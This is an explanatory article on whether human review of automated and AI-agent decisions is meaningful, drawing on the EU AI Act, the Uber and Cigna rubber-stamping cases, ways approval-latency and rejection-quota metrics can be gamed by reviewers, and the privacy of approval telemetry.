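Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

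Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that provide or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't require a general record of how long a reviewer took or what they read. The requirements are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log has to identify them, though this wouldn't show how carefully they looked.

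These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

### Why judges called Uber's reviews symbolic

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had investigated the alleged fraud and made the decisions themselves. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, relying on Uber's explanation that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account permanently.

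Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the appeal judges rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act. The judges wanted facts to support Uber's explanation, but Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. There had also been no personal contact with the drivers, who therefore had no chance to correct a mistake before losing their income.

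Uber could show little about the reviewers and their work, and this counted against it. Neither the approval rate nor the time per case was central to the finding. Two people can agree without either of them examining the case, so Uber's rule that two people must agree does not show that anyone did, even though it sounds much stronger than one click on an approval prompt.

The ruling is limited evidence of whether human review protects drivers. The drivers had asked for information about how Uber reached its decisions, so the judges did not have to decide whether better reviews would have cleared any of them. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the information they were owed and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU, the drivers' union.

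In a much larger case in August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers suspected of fraud or given low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine is therefore less informative about rubber-stamping than the 2023 ruling, which concerned decisions that employees did take part in. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, and it has appealed. On 8 October, the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final judicial decision.

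### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

In the dispute over the US health insurer Cigna, the main evidence was the time doctors spent on each case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna used software called PxDx to check each treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. When the two did not match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 denials took ten seconds.

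The 1.2 seconds is an average, so some claims could have received much more attention. But an average also limits how many did. If doctors spent an average of m seconds on each claim, then

share of claims that received at least t seconds ≤ m / t.

With an average review time of m = 1.2 seconds, at most 4% of the claims could have received 30 seconds or more, even if the doctors spent no time on the others. The same formula works for an agent log that reports only average latency, but time that reviewers spend away from their desks raises the average and often makes the limit too high.

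Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it happened after treatment. If the software matched codes accurately, a doctor who read every file might have changed few of the results. But patients could still be left with the bill, and they argued that their insurance plans had promised that a doctor would judge whether the treatment was medically necessary.

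Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage the judge was deciding whether the allegations could support a legal claim, and had not found that the doctors' reviews were inadequate.

### Approving for oneself and deciding about others

Uber's drivers and Cigna's patients had no say over who reviewed their cases. But a developer who approves a command on their own computer is usually accepting a risk to their own work. In that case, the approval isn't a significant decision about another person, so the test of meaningful involvement doesn't apply, and the developer can choose to skim the prompt and accept the consequences.

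The test is relevant when an agent's action decides something about another person. If an agent proposes to reject a job applicant or suspend a customer's account, the employee who answers the prompt is in the same position as the ICO's hiring manager. The approval log may then be evidence of whether the applicant or customer received a real review. The ICO warned in October 2026 that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" and asked for evidence on agents and data protection by 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

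Allow-rules are hard to classify under this scheme. In its draft, the ICO distinguishes software that applies a simple rule made by a person from software that evaluates personal information. When a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the shop has made the decision and the software just applies it. A person also writes an allow-rule for sending rejection letters in advance, but if the agent judges which applicants are unsuitable, that person has approved only the sending of the letters, and no one has considered the applicants.

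Many agent accidents fall between these cases. For example, a forced push can destroy the work of a colleague who never agreed to the risk, even though it isn't a decision about that colleague. If an agent leaks customer records, the company may have broken its separate duty to keep personal data secure. A regulator investigating the leak could reasonably ask the questions the judges asked Uber, such as what the person who approved the action knew and whether they had enough information to refuse.

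### When the signals become targets

An organisation that expects such questions will want its logs to look good. That can make the logs less informative, because a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to improve it (Goodhart's law).

Latency is the easiest signal to improve artificially. If a company disables the "Yes" button for the first five seconds of every prompt, approvals of short requests will always pass a check against the reading-time floor, even if the developer spends the extra time looking at another window. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, this applies to any request of up to 19 words.

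Delays can sometimes help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, including one that made them wait for it. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance, although people disliked the ones that worked best. A developer who faces a hundred delays a day may respond differently from a volunteer in a short experiment, and can often avoid the delays by turning on auto-approve.

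If the software records when the button became available, an analyst can still measure the time from then to the click. A developer who always clicks 0.3 seconds after the button unlocks, whether the request is ten words long or 80, is probably waiting for it to unlock.

Rejection quotas do more damage. Suppose a company requires its developers to reject at least 5% of prompts, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who met the quota by rejecting prompts at random would reject 1,000 of 20,000, bringing the approval rate down to a healthier-looking 95%. On average, those rejections would block one dangerous request and 999 harmless ones, and 19 dangerous requests would still go ahead.

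A developer can also meet the quota without losing work by rejecting a command and then approving it when the agent proposes it again. An analyst can look for such pairs, but some will be legitimate, because the developer may have checked something in between.

Comparing rejection rates across risk levels would expose developers who refuse at random. But developers who know about this check could refuse every command containing "delete", and their rejections would rise with risk even though they hadn't assessed any of the commands. Catching this requires planted requests with harmless counterparts, which are also better evidence that developers are paying attention than any of the ordinary signals.

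Pressure to reach particular outcomes can also undermine human review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The assessors may read every claim and still have little freedom to act on what they find. The ICO warns that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. A developer whose manager complains about every delay lacks that confidence, and a log of approvals will not show that pressure.

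Organisations can reduce gaming by using the signals to find badly designed prompts rather than to set pay or rank employees, because developers then gain nothing by waiting before they click. If half the team approves one kind of request in under a second, the company could rewrite the prompt, write a narrow allow-rule or move the work into a sandbox.

### The privacy of the people who approve

A record of how long a named developer takes to approve an agent's action is personal data under the GDPR. Over several months, the timestamps can show when someone starts work, how long they take for lunch and when they are tired. Some developers may answer slowly because they have dyslexia or are reading in a second language. A company that compared all its staff against one standard of speed could penalise people for a disability.

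In December 2023, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million, partly over data from workers' handheld scanners. One indicator flagged employees who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and others flagged pauses. The CNIL considered this excessively intrusive. Amazon disputed the decision, which is better read as a regulator's view than as settled law. The monitoring also had a different purpose from approval telemetry. A warehouse can check the quality of shelving in other ways, but there are few other ways to check whether a reviewer has read something. Still, an organisation that flags both very fast and very slow approvals would be collecting much the same kind of data.

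Using approval latency to discipline reviewers would raise the question of whether a human was meaningfully involved in the disciplinary decision. In the ICO's draft, an algorithm that sets a factory worker's pay from predicted productivity, with no human review, makes a solely automated decision, while a manager who examines clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved. Automatically cutting the bonus of any reviewer with a low median latency would also be a solely automated decision, and managers could not change that by approving a list of names without looking at each case. Under the AI Act, an AI system meant to monitor and evaluate employees' performance can count as high-risk.

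Accuracy conflicts with privacy here. Comparing a person's latency with their own baseline requires a detailed record of that person. Team averages are less intrusive, but they can hide a reviewer who approves everything. Employees generally have a right to know that their employer is monitoring them and why, but the more precisely they know the thresholds, the more easily they can satisfy them.

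Part of the conflict is avoidable. The software could compare a developer's approval times for short and long requests on the developer's own computer, then delete the individual times. It would send the company only a combined result for a team large enough to hide each person. Developers could see their own figures and might slow down after noticing that they approve deletions as quickly as file reads. The company could no longer prove that a particular person read a particular request. That may be acceptable for a coding team that approves its own agents' work. It would be much harder to accept when staff approve an agent's decisions about job applicants or customers, who may one day ask for evidence that someone considered their case.
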